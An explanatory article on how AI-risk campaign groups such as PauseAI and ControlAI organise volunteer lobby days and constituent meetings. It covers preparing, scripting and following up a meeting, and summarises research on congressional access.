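# Volunteer lobby days and constituent meetings on AI risk

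## What a volunteer lobby day is, and the case made for it

A lobby day is an organised event where many volunteers go to one legislature to meet their own legislators, or the legislators' staff, and ask for some action. Campaign groups run them for many causes. People worried about advanced artificial intelligence now hold them in Washington, US state capitals, Westminster and Brussels.

In Britain, a lobby day is called a mass lobby. The UK Parliament's guidance page *Lobbying Parliament* defines it as many people writing ahead to MPs or peers and booking meetings at Parliament for the same day, usually alongside a rally in London. Save the Children expected thousands of people at one on 9 July 2025. According to the National Council of Nonprofits, the organising body in the United States normally briefs its volunteers, prepares material for them to leave in each office and collects their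 reports afterwards. Lobby days on AI follow the same pattern. Volunteers who applied for PauseAI's *PauseCon US*, held in Washington in April 2026, signed up for training workshops, meetings with their House and Senate offices, and a demonstration outside the Capitol.

### Constituents, staffers and asks

A constituent is a person who lives in the area a legislator represents. For Congress, that area is the House member's district or the senator's state, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Casework in Congressional Offices* (2021). Someone who lives in a US state therefore has at least three congressional offices to approach, one representative's and two senators'. A British MP represents everyone who lives in the constituency, regardless of how they voted. That is about 73,000 people on average, according to the House of Commons Library's *A guide to casework*.

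A constituent meeting is a scheduled conversation between constituents and their legislator or the legislator's staff. In Congress, constituents usually meet with a staffer. PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide*, a manual for people with no political experience, warns readers that they are unlikely to meet the legislator.

Each meeting has an "ask", the specific action the visitors request. In PauseAI's sample, they ask whether the representative will cosponsor a bill requiring safety evaluations of AI systems above some level of capability. Cosponsoring means formally adding one's name to another member's bill. Volunteers with no bill to support can ask for something less specific, such as that the legislator talk to colleagues about AI safety.

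One British volunteer described such a meeting in *Possible mistake EAs are making*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out where their time and money do the most good). Three residents of an Oxford constituency met their MP and asked the MP to sign an open letter about AI companies' liability for harm. The volunteer, who had never met an MP before, expected the meeting to last ten minutes, but it lasted forty-five. The MP had not yet read the letter and did not promise to sign it, but later did.

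### What the volunteers fear, and what they want

The volunteers' central fear is loss of control. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the volunteers think that nobody could control it and that it could end human civilisation, a warning PauseAI attributes to leading AI scientists and whistleblowers. Many supporters come to the issue through more immediate concerns. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review of that group's first year, mentions lost jobs and autonomous weapons, and treats both as serious in themselves and as issues that can lead people to worry about loss of control. The volunteers' most ambitious request is an international treaty that halts frontier development, the building of the most capable systems. Smaller requests include compulsory third-party testing and a law making developers liable for harm their systems cause.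 Campaigners disagree about the smaller requests. PauseAI US asks for the treaty but expects the request to have most of its effect by making moderate measures easier to pass, whereas ControlAI wants a global prohibition on superintelligence and does not support policies that do not address the risk of extinction, such as a moratorium on data centres.

### The organisations

PauseAI began in Utrecht in May 2023, when Joep Meindertsma put a job on hold to start it. Its first public action, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It is now a federation of national chapters. PauseAI US shares the name but is a separate, independently run nonprofit with more than 50 local groups in 25 states. PauseAI UK belongs to the federation and costs about £100,000 a year to run.

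ControlAI works mainly through paid staff, who draft bills and brief legislators. It wrote the bill against superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the Commons. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, notes that this type of bill very rarely becomes law. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 more than 125 UK lawmakers had backed ControlAI's campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat.

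The Torchbearer Community is a volunteer group launched in 2025 by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, the founders of the AI company Conjecture. It is close to ControlAI, some of whose staff helped found it and are members. Two Torchbearer members disclosed this when they assessed ControlAI's work, including lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*.

Encode is older than any of these. Sneha Revanur launched it in July 2020 while in high school, and it now has paid executives and an office in Washington.

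### Other ways of reaching a legislator

Emails, calls and petitions go to the same offices, but they don't require anyone to sit down and talk. They also take far less effort to produce, so the campaigns' own counts of them are much higher than their counts of meetings. PauseAI US reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails, but doesn't say how many of the meetings were held by volunteers rather than staff. The gap is wider for Torchbearer Community, whose *Our impact* lists dozens of in-person meetings with politicians and 140,000 messages sent to lawmakers through an online tool it runs with ControlAI.

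A protest needs no appointment and is aimed at the press and passers-by as much as at legislators. Organisers like to hold protests alongside lobby days. PauseAI US, for example, called a demonstration on the Capitol lawn for the same days as its volunteers' meetings. The authorities keep the two separate. Visitors to Westminster may hand their MP a leaflet, but may not protest in Central Lobby, the hall where the public goes to meet MPs.

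Testimony at a hearing goes to a committee and into the public record, and the witness need not be a constituent of any committee member. In paid lobbying, a client pays the person who makes the visit. The U.S. Code defines a "lobbyist" as someone a client pays for services that include more than one lobbying contact, and who spends at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. The same law does not count testimony to a committee as a lobbying contact. Tax law, which limits what charities may spend on lobbying, defines the word differently, and its "grassroots lobbying" is not what campaigners mean by the phrase. The term "volunteer lobbying" avoids the confusion. A single organisation may combine volunteer lobbying, testimony and paid lobbying. Encode has brought people to Washington for weeks of action on Capitol Hill and testified before state legislatures,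 and it has also hired a law firm to lobby for it in Nebraska, as the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reported.

Staff briefings are the easiest of these to confuse with constituent meetings. In a staff briefing, an organisation's paid employees inform a legislator, who may represent an area where those employees have never lived. Leticia García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes briefing more than 70 UK parliamentarians for ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. About a third of them sat in the House of Lords. Peers have no constituents, so a volunteer who meets one is lobbying but not holding a constituent meeting.

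### Hard cases

An address usually settles who is a constituent. Three cases take more thought, and all of them came up at PauseCon.

A meeting with a representative is still a constituent meeting when some of the supporters live in other districts, as long as at least one person in the room lives in the representative's own district. That person is the natural one to lead it. PauseAI advises volunteers to bring people from several backgrounds and organisations to make constituent concern more visible, but this works only if the extra people live in the district. Residency is mostly not a problem when meeting a senator, since anyone from the state is a constituent.

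Legislatures have conventions about helping people from outside a member's district or constituency, though these mainly concern casework, the help an office gives individuals in dealing with government. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of House guidance, members should take particular care when helping people from outside the district and should not spend official resources on their casework. A conversation about AI policy is not casework, so the guidance does not rule it out. Westminster is stricter in tone. In a statement recorded in Hansard (2024), the official record of debates, the Speaker reminded MPs that they usually deal only with their own constituents' cases and should refer other people to the right member. The House of Commons Library draws a broader rule from the same convention, that people should take issues to their own MP.

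The second case is an organiser who attends a meeting in place of a constituent who cannot come. The constituent's address may have secured the meeting, and the office learns that one resident cared enough to request it. But nobody who lives in the area is there to answer questions about why the resident cares. If the organiser is a paid employee, the meeting is a staff briefing, and a campaign that counts it as a constituent meeting overstates what its volunteers did.

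Someone who works for an AI-safety organisation but comes in a private capacity is a constituent if they live in the district, and a volunteer if their employer is not paying for the visit. The office should still take their job into account, because their alarm about AI is weaker evidence of what their neighbours think than a nurse's or a shopkeeper's would be.

Residents who can't vote are constituents too, which matters for a group like Encode that grew out of high schools. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) states the general principle in its chapter on casework, which says that members have equal obligations to all constituents, regardless of party or campaign donations.

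### The argument in five premises

In its guide, PauseAI argues for constituent meetings in a few sentences and leaves some steps unstated. With those steps included, the argument has five premises.

1. Legislators want to be re-elected.
2. They are unsure what their voters think about AI.
3. Few voters visit.
4. A visit changes what the office believes about voters in the area.
5. That belief changes what the legislator does.

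If all five hold, constituents who visit can change what their legislator does, and a lobby day can do the same in many offices at once.

In Premise 1, PauseAI reasons that members of Congress who want to keep their seats have to choose issues that are popular at home, so they need to know what their constituents think. Premise 2 is that they do not already know this. The argument needs Premise 2 because an office with good local polling on AI would learn little about opinion from three visitors.

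The third premise is that most people never call or write to their congressional office, let alone meet anyone there. PauseAI concludes that those who do can have a "massive, outsized impact". PauseAI UK relies on the same premise when it describes success as having twenty volunteers in each constituency, all of whom turn up when they get a meeting with their MP. Twenty people are roughly one in 3,650 of an average constituency, so they could represent a wider body of opinion only to an MP who seldom meets such a group.

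The volunteers usually talk to a staffer, so premise 4 depends on the staffer forming a view of local opinion and passing it on to the legislator. Premise 5 doesn't specify what the legislator then does. The legislator might sign a letter, cosponsor a bill, ask a question at a hearing or cast a vote, and these differ a good deal in the effort and political risk they involve.

The visitors bring information about voters, and none of the five premises requires them to convince anybody that AI is dangerous. PauseAI gives the example of a member of the European Parliament who told its campaigners that she agreed with them but could not act without public support. The story comes from the campaign itself and concerns one unnamed politician, but she is in the situation the argument describes, already persuaded about AI but held back by the electorate. Torchbearer Community's *Coordination takes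 a team* recounts that Torchbearer's founders started from a similar idea, that legislators need to hear from ordinary citizens as well as from technical experts.

In practice volunteers attempt persuasion too. PauseAI tells them to cite worried experts and to explain the problem before making their request. ControlAI thinks expert briefings and constituent pressure reinforce each other. Its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that support in Parliament became easier to win after the first 40 or 50 backers. By then more constituents were emailing their MPs, and MPs could see colleagues they trusted joining in. Because these changes happened together, the account cannot show how much the constituents contributed, and they were sending emails rather than holding meetings.

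Felix De Simone, the organising director of PauseAI US, says another reason to go to Congress is that other groups are already there. Some of them describe AI as an arms race that the United States has to win, and he fears they would persuade Congress to go ahead at full speed if PauseAI US stayed away.

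## How a meeting is prepared, scripted and followed up

An office learns about its voters from a visit only if the visitors spend some of their time on that subject, and how they spend their time depends largely on the script a campaign gives them. PauseAI's US guide, which credits De Simone, covers everything from the first request to the second meeting. It is mostly practitioners' advice, but some of it covers questions that the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that works with congressional offices and trains advocates, has asked staffers. The foundation's *Face-to-Face with Congress* draws on almost 450 survey responses from 2010 to 2013. Such surveys record what staffers say they find useful, which may differ from what changes a legislator's position.

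### Getting the appointment

Volunteers start with the legislator's website, which may have a form for requesting meetings. If it doesn't, they email or phone. PauseAI tells them to request the meeting four to six weeks ahead and to phone if they have heard nothing after two weeks. According to Roll Call's *Report Outlines Constituent Meeting Do's and Don'ts* (2014), schedulers told the Foundation that they prefer two to four weeks' notice, so the extra time is mainly useful for following up with an office that doesn't reply. In the same research, 64% of staffers preferred the request to come from a constituent, and only 7% preferred a group's Washington representative. At PauseCon, De Simone booked the volunteers' meetings for them, which spared them a daunting step but lost the advantage of having a constituent make the request.

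PauseAI ranks an in-person meeting at the Washington office first, an online meeting with the same office second, and the district office last, because Washington staffers handle policy while district staffers mostly handle casework. In *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives*, a Pittsburgh volunteer with no technical background recommends starting at the district office instead. The volunteer reports that appointments there were often available within a week, and suggests using a first meeting with a senator's local staff to get the name of the person in Washington who covers AI. *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper, 2017), a Congressional Management Foundation report, gives some support to both approaches. Asked what groups should do more of, 79% of congressional staffers said getting to know the legislative assistant who covers their issue, and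 62% said getting to know the district or state director. For someone who can't easily travel to Washington, the district office seems a reasonable place to start.

Before the meeting, PauseAI advises volunteers to look up what the legislator has said about AI, which AI bills they have supported, which committees they sit on and what else they care about. Staffers' complaints support this advice. In the Congressional Management Foundation's *What to Expect When Meeting Members of Congress & Staff*, a set of training slides, 78% of staffers said that visitors very or somewhat frequently didn't know the member's relevant committee assignments, and 87% said the same about the member's history on the issue.

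Volunteers research a legislator so that they can connect AI to the legislator's priorities. PauseAI suggests that a legislator interested in labour may worry about lost jobs, and one interested in national security about malicious use. ControlAI warns against changing the message to please a particular party or person, because legislators will notice the inconsistency and stop trusting the messenger. Volunteers can follow both pieces of advice by opening with a different concern for each legislator and keeping the rest of the message the same. For example, they could talk about jobs to one senator and hackers to another, then ask both for the same treaty. Hiding a fear of extinction from one of the senators would go against ControlAI's advice.

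### The half hour

PauseAI's sample agenda lasts thirty minutes. *Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres, 2026) includes a card, *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, for people to consult during meetings with congressional offices. The card uses material from both ControlAI and PauseAI, and its agenda also lasts thirty minutes, but it divides the time quite differently from PauseAI's guide.

| Part of the meeting | PauseAI's guide | *Meeting Cheat Sheet* |
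|---|---|---|
| Introductions | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| The issue | 10 minutes, including a personal story | 20 minutes: who is concerned (5), key concepts (7), solutions (8) |
| The ask | 5 minutes | 8 minutes, shared with questions |
| Questions | 10 minutes, mostly for the visitors to ask about the legislator's views | Shared with the ask |

In PauseAI's version, the visitor spends the ten minutes on the issue telling a story that covers the context, the problem, how it affects them, the solution and what lawmakers can do. The sample visitor is a parent who is frightened for a child's future. Torres's agenda has no slot for a personal story, so a volunteer who followed it exactly would deliver something close to a staff briefing on AI, and the office would learn very little about the voter.

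The card's list of lessons comes from García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings for ControlAI. Torres's page calls these congressional briefings, but they were with UK parliamentarians, and only 14 were with staffers alone. ControlAI's advice may still be good, but it comes from paid advisers who usually spoke to the legislator directly.

Staffers say they want the information that the card leaves out. Fitch and colleagues report a survey of about 200 congressional staffers on the messages they receive from constituents. In that survey, 91% said information on how a bill would affect the district or state was helpful, but only 9% said they received it frequently. For personal stories, the figures were 79% and 18%. These answers concern written messages, but staffers have similar complaints about meetings. In the Foundation's slides, 90% said visitors frequently had no data on local impact,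 and 55% said visitors frequently told no personal story.

These volunteers have trouble showing a local impact, because extinction would affect every district equally. The frightened parent in PauseAI's example could live in any of them. Volunteers can be more specific about nearer-term problems, for example by saying how many people at a large local employer do work that AI could take over.

Both agendas also leave the ask until late, fifteen minutes in for PauseAI and at least twenty-two for Torres. In its slides, the Foundation advises delivering the message in the first five minutes, which seems wise when a vote or an overrunning meeting can cut the conversation short. A parliamentarian interrupted ControlAI's explanation of the danger to ask what they could do about it, and García Martínez has since brought up the next step earlier. A volunteer could state the ask in the introduction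 and return to it later.

Some evidence suggests that training helps people do all this. The Foundation gave 44 food-bank representatives more than 40 hours of training over four months, then surveyed the congressional staffers they met. Fitch and colleagues report that 97% of those staffers called the trainees very prepared, while only 12% of congressional staffers in general said this of the typical constituent they meet. But a lobby day has time for only a fraction of that training, and the trainees already knew their subject. The study also had no untrained comparison group and didn't measure whether any legislator acted differently.

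### Explaining the danger and answering objections

Both PauseAI and ControlAI tell people to rely on experts' authority when they raise extinction. According to García Martínez, a campaigner who simply says that AI could cause extinction will be asked how, and then has to prove it. García Martínez instead begins with a 2023 statement by AI scientists and company heads that reducing this risk should be a global priority, shows the parliamentarian its signatories, and then gives plain explanations that the parliamentarian could repeat to a colleague. One is that engineers train an AI system on data instead of writing its abilities line by line, as they would with ordinary software, so they do not fully understand how it works.

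The card gives answers to eleven common objections, some of them reasonable. If a staffer suspects that company heads are exaggerating the danger to attract investment, the volunteer can point out that Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI scientist, left Google to warn about it, and that some employees gave up large sums to speak publicly. García Martínez also advises finding out the reason for an objection. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous, and the useful reply was to ask whether boards always prevent harm.

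Other answers on the card overreach. If a staffer says that experts disagree, the volunteer is supposed to reply that they disagree only about how large the risk is and how soon it will arrive, and that even the lowest estimate is 10%. This is wrong, because some prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun, put the risk far lower. Another claim on the card is that AI's creators understand about 3% of how it works. The number comes from a podcast where Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that "maybe" they understood 3%. A staffer who knows this will have less reason to believe the volunteer's other claims.

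ControlAI recommends admitting when a question is outside one's expertise and being open about how certain one is, which would prevent such mistakes. This should be easier for volunteers than for paid advisers, since nobody expects a nurse, for example, to know how export controls work.

García Martínez also suggests trying out new arguments on staffers, who ask more questions than their bosses and say more frankly what they haven't understood. Volunteers who lobby Congress will mostly meet with staffers, so they would be trying out these arguments in their actual lobbying meetings. Staffers' predictions are less reliable. Early on, staffers and MPs told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians later did.

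### Handouts and follow-up

PauseAI suggests giving staffers a two-page summary, and Torres's handout is four pages long. Congressional staffers seem to want shorter materials, and to get them earlier. Fitch and colleagues report that only about a third of 49 House chiefs of staff, a small sample, agreed that most materials left behind on lobby days were helpful. In a larger survey, 76% of staffers wanted groups to send materials in advance more often. A single page that covers the ask and the local impact and arrives a few days before the meeting would fit these findings best.

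PauseAI's guide divides the follow-up into three stages. On the day of the meeting, volunteers send an email that thanks the staffer and repeats the ask. Two weeks later, they write again with any new information and ask whether the legislator has decided. After four weeks or more, they can request another meeting, for example because the bill has passed out of committee. PauseAI tells volunteers who want to influence a vote to meet the office at least one or two weeks beforehand.

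These intervals are rules of thumb. In its slides, the Foundation just advises following up as soon as possible. García Martínez recommends "relentless" follow-up with parliamentarians who haven't replied, and reports that nobody has been angry about it and some have been grateful, though people who were irritated may have said nothing. García Martínez also says that parliamentarians are usually polite in meetings, and that only actions, such as signing a statement or introducing a colleague, show real support. This is a good reason to send the two-week email, which asks about an action.

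Follow-up can also make the volunteer useful to the office. PauseAI's *Tips for effective lobbying*, written for volunteers in any country, recommends sending regular updates on AI so that the legislator comes to rely on the volunteer for information. After the Hugging Face incident, a cyberattack that began with an OpenAI test, the Pittsburgh volunteer sent the office news coverage and analysis, which led to a longer meeting with the legislative assistant who covers AI. No law or public statement had resulted when the volunteer wrote.

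### A worked example

The people and the meeting in this example are invented, but the bill is real. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to submit them to a federal evaluation programme.

A nurse at a county hospital wants to meet one of her senators, who sits on the Senate Commerce Committee, where the bill is stuck. She requests a meeting through the form on the senator's website five weeks ahead and phones after two weeks without a reply. The office offers her a half-hour video call on 24 September 2026 with Daniel, the legislative assistant who covers technology. While preparing, she finds that the senator once asked a witness about the safety of chatbots for children. A few days before the meeting, she emails Daniel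 a page with her requests, the bill's name and a paragraph about the hospital.

She opens by saying who she is and what she wants. "Thank you for seeing me. I've been a nurse here for nineteen years. I'm worried that companies are building AI that nobody will be able to control, and I have two things to ask the senator. I was glad to see the senator's question about chatbots and children, because I think it's part of the same problem."

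She shows Daniel the 2023 statement and some of its signatories, and says she takes the word "extinction" seriously because of who signed. Then she tells her story: "Last winter one type of infusion pump on our wards started giving the wrong dose. We were able to take all sixty out of use that afternoon because we knew where they were and how to turn them off. With AI, the companies are trying to build something smarter than us, and a lot of scientists don't think they'd be able to turn it off. We're the only hospital for 90,000 people. I don't want us to find out afterwards that the scientists were right."

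Her primary ask is that the senator publicly say the United States should seek an international agreement to stop anyone building superintelligence. If the senator isn't ready for that, her fallback is to ask the senator to cosponsor the bill and ask the committee's chair to hold a vote on it. Daniel says he can't speak for his boss, which PauseAI warns is what staffers usually say. Then he asks whether her plan is for America to stop and let China win.

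"No, I wouldn't want us to stop on our own," she says. "I'm asking for a deal that both countries have to keep. If nobody can control an AI, it doesn't help us that an American company built it. We didn't trust the Soviet Union either, but we made arms control deals with them and checked that they complied. I can't tell you exactly how you'd check this one, but I've read that very few places can make the most advanced chips, so that might be where to start. I can find someone who knows more."

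Her answer is close to what campaigners advise. Connor Leahy, who leads ControlAI's work in the United States, told volunteers at PauseCon about a hostile staffer who asked much the same thing. The staffer became less dismissive when Leahy agreed that stopping alone would be foolish. The card also mentions the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-damaging chemicals, which 197 countries joined. She was right to leave that out, because manufacturers had substitutes for those chemicals and no government expected the chemicals to decide a war. She also avoids claiming that China would agree, which she can't know. Daniel could still object that the evaluation bill would slow down only American companies, and she should have an answer ready. In the Foundation's slides, the most common complaint, from 95% of staffers, was that visitors didn't understand the negative consequences of what they wanted.

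With ten minutes left, she asks what the senator would need to see before taking a position. Daniel says that hardly anyone from the state has raised the subject. That afternoon she sends him this email:

> Dear Daniel,
>
> Thank you for talking to me this morning. I asked whether the senator would publicly support an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. If that isn't possible yet, I hope the senator will cosponsor the AI Risk Evaluation Act and ask for a committee vote. You asked how we could be sure that China was keeping its side of a deal. I've attached a short explanation by someone who works on this and is happy to speak to you. You also said you hadn't heard much about this from people at home. Two other nurses on my ward share my worries and would like to come with me to your local office. I'll write again on 8 October to ask whether the senator has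 made a decision.

By then she might have news to include. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that Hawley had sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face incident, with answers due by 1 October. If there is still no decision in late October, she can ask for the meeting with her colleagues. She has until January 2027, when the current Congress ends and the bill lapses. After that, a member would have to reintroduce it, and she would have to ask the senator to cosponsor the new version.

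### Disputes over wording and asks

The nurse asked for an "agreement", the word Leahy would have chosen. At PauseCon, Leahy advised volunteers to say "multilateral agreement" because "treaty" has a narrower meaning in American law and requires the Senate's approval. One volunteer disagreed, arguing that a think-tank expert should observe this distinction but a worried constituent needn't, and that "treaty" fits on a sign. No study has compared the two words. ControlAI advises campaigners to protect the essential parts of a proposal and compromise on the rest, which suggests that the choice shouldn't matter much. If the essential part is that the deal binds both countries, a volunteer can use either word and accept the staffer's correction.

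There is more evidence on whether to begin with extinction or with nearer harms, but most of it concerns the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder new to AI safety, cites a March 2026 trial in which Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job loss scored 58 and human extinction came last with 14. Trippenbach and colleagues also favour nearer harms in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). According to its summary, people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find little in a story about extinction that relates to themselves.

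In its international tips, PauseAI instead tells volunteers to call the situation an emergency and the risk existential. García Martínez thinks that people who believe humanity could go extinct help nobody by hiding that belief. The essay against leading with extinction concedes that the message worked on British parliamentarians. But ControlAI didn't test a milder statement alongside its own, so nobody knows whether one would have attracted more signatories.

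*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the most relevant experiment. In late 2021, researchers sent each of about 7,300 US state legislators one of six emails about AI, chosen at random. Emails built around a story, such as a man's wrongful arrest because of facial recognition, got 30% more engagement than emails with only basic information about the organisation that sent them. Stories did about as well as expert information, and social and ethical themes did as well as economic ones. Engagement meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending a webinar, so the experiment didn't measure support for a bill. The themes Schiff and Schiff describe also don't include extinction. The experiment is a reason to tell a story, but it doesn't show which danger to raise first.

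A constituent has less choice than a campaign about which concerns to raise. If they came because they fear human extinction but never mention it, they leave the office with a false impression of what its own voter cares about. They can still begin with a local problem, provided they bring up extinction before the meeting ends.

Campaigners also disagree about whether to make one large request or support a moderate bill. A large request is more candid for people who think only a global halt would be enough. A moderate bill gives the office something it can do now, and volunteers can check the public list of cosponsors to see whether it did. At PauseCon, volunteers asked for a treaty first, with the evaluation bill as a more moderate option, although they disagreed about whether the bill was serious regulation or mostly a way to send a message. Some local groups let people choose. PauseAI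 Phoenix's *AI Safety Lobbying Workshop* pointed participants to ready-made emails and call scripts for either one. The Pittsburgh volunteer chose something in between, asking for work towards a treaty and for a non-binding resolution that the United States should pursue one. A resolution makes particular sense in the House, which doesn't vote on treaties but can pass resolutions.

Nobody has tested these combinations on legislators. If volunteers bring a fallback request, the office may agree to that easier option and consider the matter closed. Bringing too many requests is also a problem. In the Foundation's slides, 84% of staffers complained of meetings with too many topics. Torres's card has three asks, one of which combines a classified briefing from the intelligence agencies with a policy briefing from ControlAI. Two related requests in a clear order seem more manageable for a volunteer.

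Opinions differ on how much a volunteer needs to know about AI. PauseAI reassures beginners that most people who visit Congress aren't experts. A longtime PauseAI volunteer, commenting on ControlAI's lessons, wrote that perseverance is worth far more than specialised knowledge. García Martínez thinks a command of detail helps earn a parliamentarian's trust, at least when the visitor is supposed to have it. In a survey, Fitch and colleagues found that staffers welcome detailed policy analysis from professional lobbyists but would rather constituents brought a short account of the local impact. A volunteer therefore needs to know the request well, including what it would cost and who would object, but can leave most of the computer science to someone else.

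A constituent can bring an expert to the meeting. Two members of ControlAI's team attended most of its briefings, and García Martínez recommends pairing people with different strengths, so that one can supply warmth and the other clarity. A PauseCon volunteer who knew the technical side paired up with De Simone, who knew the policy, and thought it worked better than covering everything alone. Citizens' Climate Lobby gives each person in a meeting a role. Experiences like these are the only evidence for working in pairs. Staffers do complain about too many visitors at once, but two is probably not too many. The greater risk is that the expert does most of the talking. If the constituent tells the story and makes the request, the staffer will at least have heard from a voter.

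## Who gets a meeting, and with whom

The nurse in the example got a video call with the assistant who covers technology. She could also have gotten no reply, a chat with an intern or half an hour with the senator. Political scientists call this result access, which covers both whether the office grants a meeting and how senior a person the visitor meets. A campaign that counts its meetings is measuring access. Influence is a separate result, a change in what the legislator does. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes access to powerful officials as often necessary, but not sufficient, for influencing policy.

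Meetings with members of Congress are harder to get than meetings with their staff. Staffers accept as many meetings as they can out of professional courtesy, according to *Outsourced Congress* (Furnas 2020), a dissertation on where Congress gets its policy information, and a meeting is little burden to them. Members have to fit visitors around committees, votes, fundraising and interviews, and they spend only part of their time in Washington.

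### The people in the office

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025) describes staff jobs using 1,377 job advertisements that members of Congress placed over about ten years. In the House, a chief of staff may supervise up to 18 full-time employees in Washington and the district. A scheduler recommends which invitations the member should accept. The legislative director briefs the member on policy and supervises the legislative assistants, who draft bills, write memos and meet constituents and advocacy groups. Legislative correspondents, who are generally entry-level, mostly answer mail but also meet constituents.

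Military legislative assistant is the only one of the job titles that includes a policy subject, so AI usually falls to a legislative assistant who also covers other subjects. Advertisements for legislative assistants list one to nine subjects each, and some House legislative directors cover up to seven themselves. A volunteer will therefore probably meet someone for whom AI is a small part of the job.

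Volunteers who drop in without an appointment may meet an intern. First Branch Forecast's *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, which draws on nearly a decade of House spending records, reports that permanent entry-level jobs are gradually declining while offices hire many more interns and other temporary staff. An intern may leave within months, so the Pittsburgh volunteer's advice to get the name of the assistant who covers AI also applies here.

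### What reaches the member

*Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* (2021), a study based on interviews with 18 senior congressional staffers and a survey of 101, describes how offices track constituents' opinions. Staff enter letters, emails and phone calls into a database and label them by subject and position. They often search the database before a vote or speech. Some offices also record who came to a town hall. But the databases are built around correspondence, so a private conversation may not be recorded. Visitors can make a record more likely by also writing to the office through its contact form.

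What the member hears depends on the staffer. In a survey experiment, the researchers asked staffers to imagine their office had received 2, 20 or 200 letters about a bill. Nearly two-thirds said they would be at least somewhat likely to mention the letters to the member. On a four-point scale of likelihood, 20 letters scored 0.92 points higher than 2. Going from 20 to 200 added another 0.44, though that difference is less certain. Letters with very similar wording scored 0.49 points lower than letters with different wording. If meetings work similarly, a group gains a lot by growing from two or three people to about twenty, the number PauseAI UK wants in each constituency.

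A staffer's own politics also affects which information gets through. Using a 2017 survey of 441 congressional staffers, Furnas found that their trust in various information sources was much more strongly associated with their own ideology than with their boss's. Volunteers who research only the legislator are preparing for someone they probably won't meet. They may not be able to look up a staffer's politics, but they can ask early on what the staffer has read about AI and found convincing.

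### The same request from constituents and from donors

Who a constituent is may also affect who in the office deals with them. LegBranch's *Are some constituent communications more likely to receive high-level attention?* describes a single congressional office in the 1970s where lower-ranked staff were more likely to answer letters from women, families and less powerful people. Kalla and Broockman tested something similar on 191 offices, using real meeting requests.

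In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, sought more House cosponsors for a bill banning a chemical. It approached every representative of one party who had not already cosponsored it. In each district, the group found about a dozen constituents among its members who had donated to political campaigns and were willing to meet their representative's office.

The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three similar ones and picked one at random from each group. CREDO emailed that office's scheduler about a meeting with "local campaign donors" and sent the schedulers at the other two the same email about "local constituents". CREDO asked for thirty minutes with the member or, failing that, with a staffer such as the chief of staff, at the district office or by phone. If nobody replied, CREDO sent only one more email.

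| Person who met the group | Email said "constituents" (127 offices) | Email said "donors" (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Washington legislative assistant or district director | 25.2% | 18.8% |
| Other district staffer | 12.6% | 10.9% |
| No meeting | 56.7% | 51.6% |

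Donors were only slightly more likely than constituents to get a meeting. Offices agreed to 31 of the 64 donor requests and 55 of the 127 constituent requests, a difference that could easily be chance. But donors met more senior people. A legislative director or someone more senior met them in 12 of 64 offices, compared with 7 of 127 for constituents. If the word "donors" had no effect, a gap that large would appear about once in 200 tries. The result for meetings with members alone is less certain, because it compares five meetings with three.

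The column for constituents is more useful to volunteers. More than half of the offices in that column gave no meeting. At the rest, visitors usually met a Washington legislative assistant or the district director, and only three groups met their representative.

Volunteers lobbying on AI risk could well do better than this. Kalla and Broockman limited CREDO to two emails so that it would treat every office alike, and they think phone calls or a visit would have secured more meetings. CREDO also insisted on its original dates when schedulers offered others, so some offices counted as refusing may have been willing to meet on another day. But the email described the visitors as part of the member's political base, which most AI risk volunteers can't claim to be.

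A visitor with a technical request could reasonably prefer to meet the legislative assistant who covers AI instead of the more senior chief of staff. Kalla and Broockman ranked a chief of staff above a legislative assistant, but the assistant may be the one who writes the memo on AI.

The experiment doesn't show why donors did better. Offices may have hoped for money, or they may have assumed that donors knew more or cared more about the bill. It also can't show whether remote meetings are as good as visits, since offices could choose either and Kalla and Broockman don't compare the two.

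Better access also did not lead to more cosponsors. Nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, including several whose offices never answered CREDO. Nine is too few to show that access makes no difference, but a campaign that had met one of them might easily have credited the meeting for a decision the representative would have made anyway.

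### Whether living in the district helps

That experiment couldn't show whether being a constituent helps, because every office knew the visitors were local. Chin, Bond and Geva tested this in *A Foot in the Door* (2000). In autumn 1996, they gave 69 House staffers in Washington a simulated scheduling exercise. They varied whether a request came from a constituent and whether it was associated with a political action committee (PAC), an organisation that collects money and gives it to candidates. Requests from constituents had a significant advantage in getting access, but requests associated with a PAC did not.

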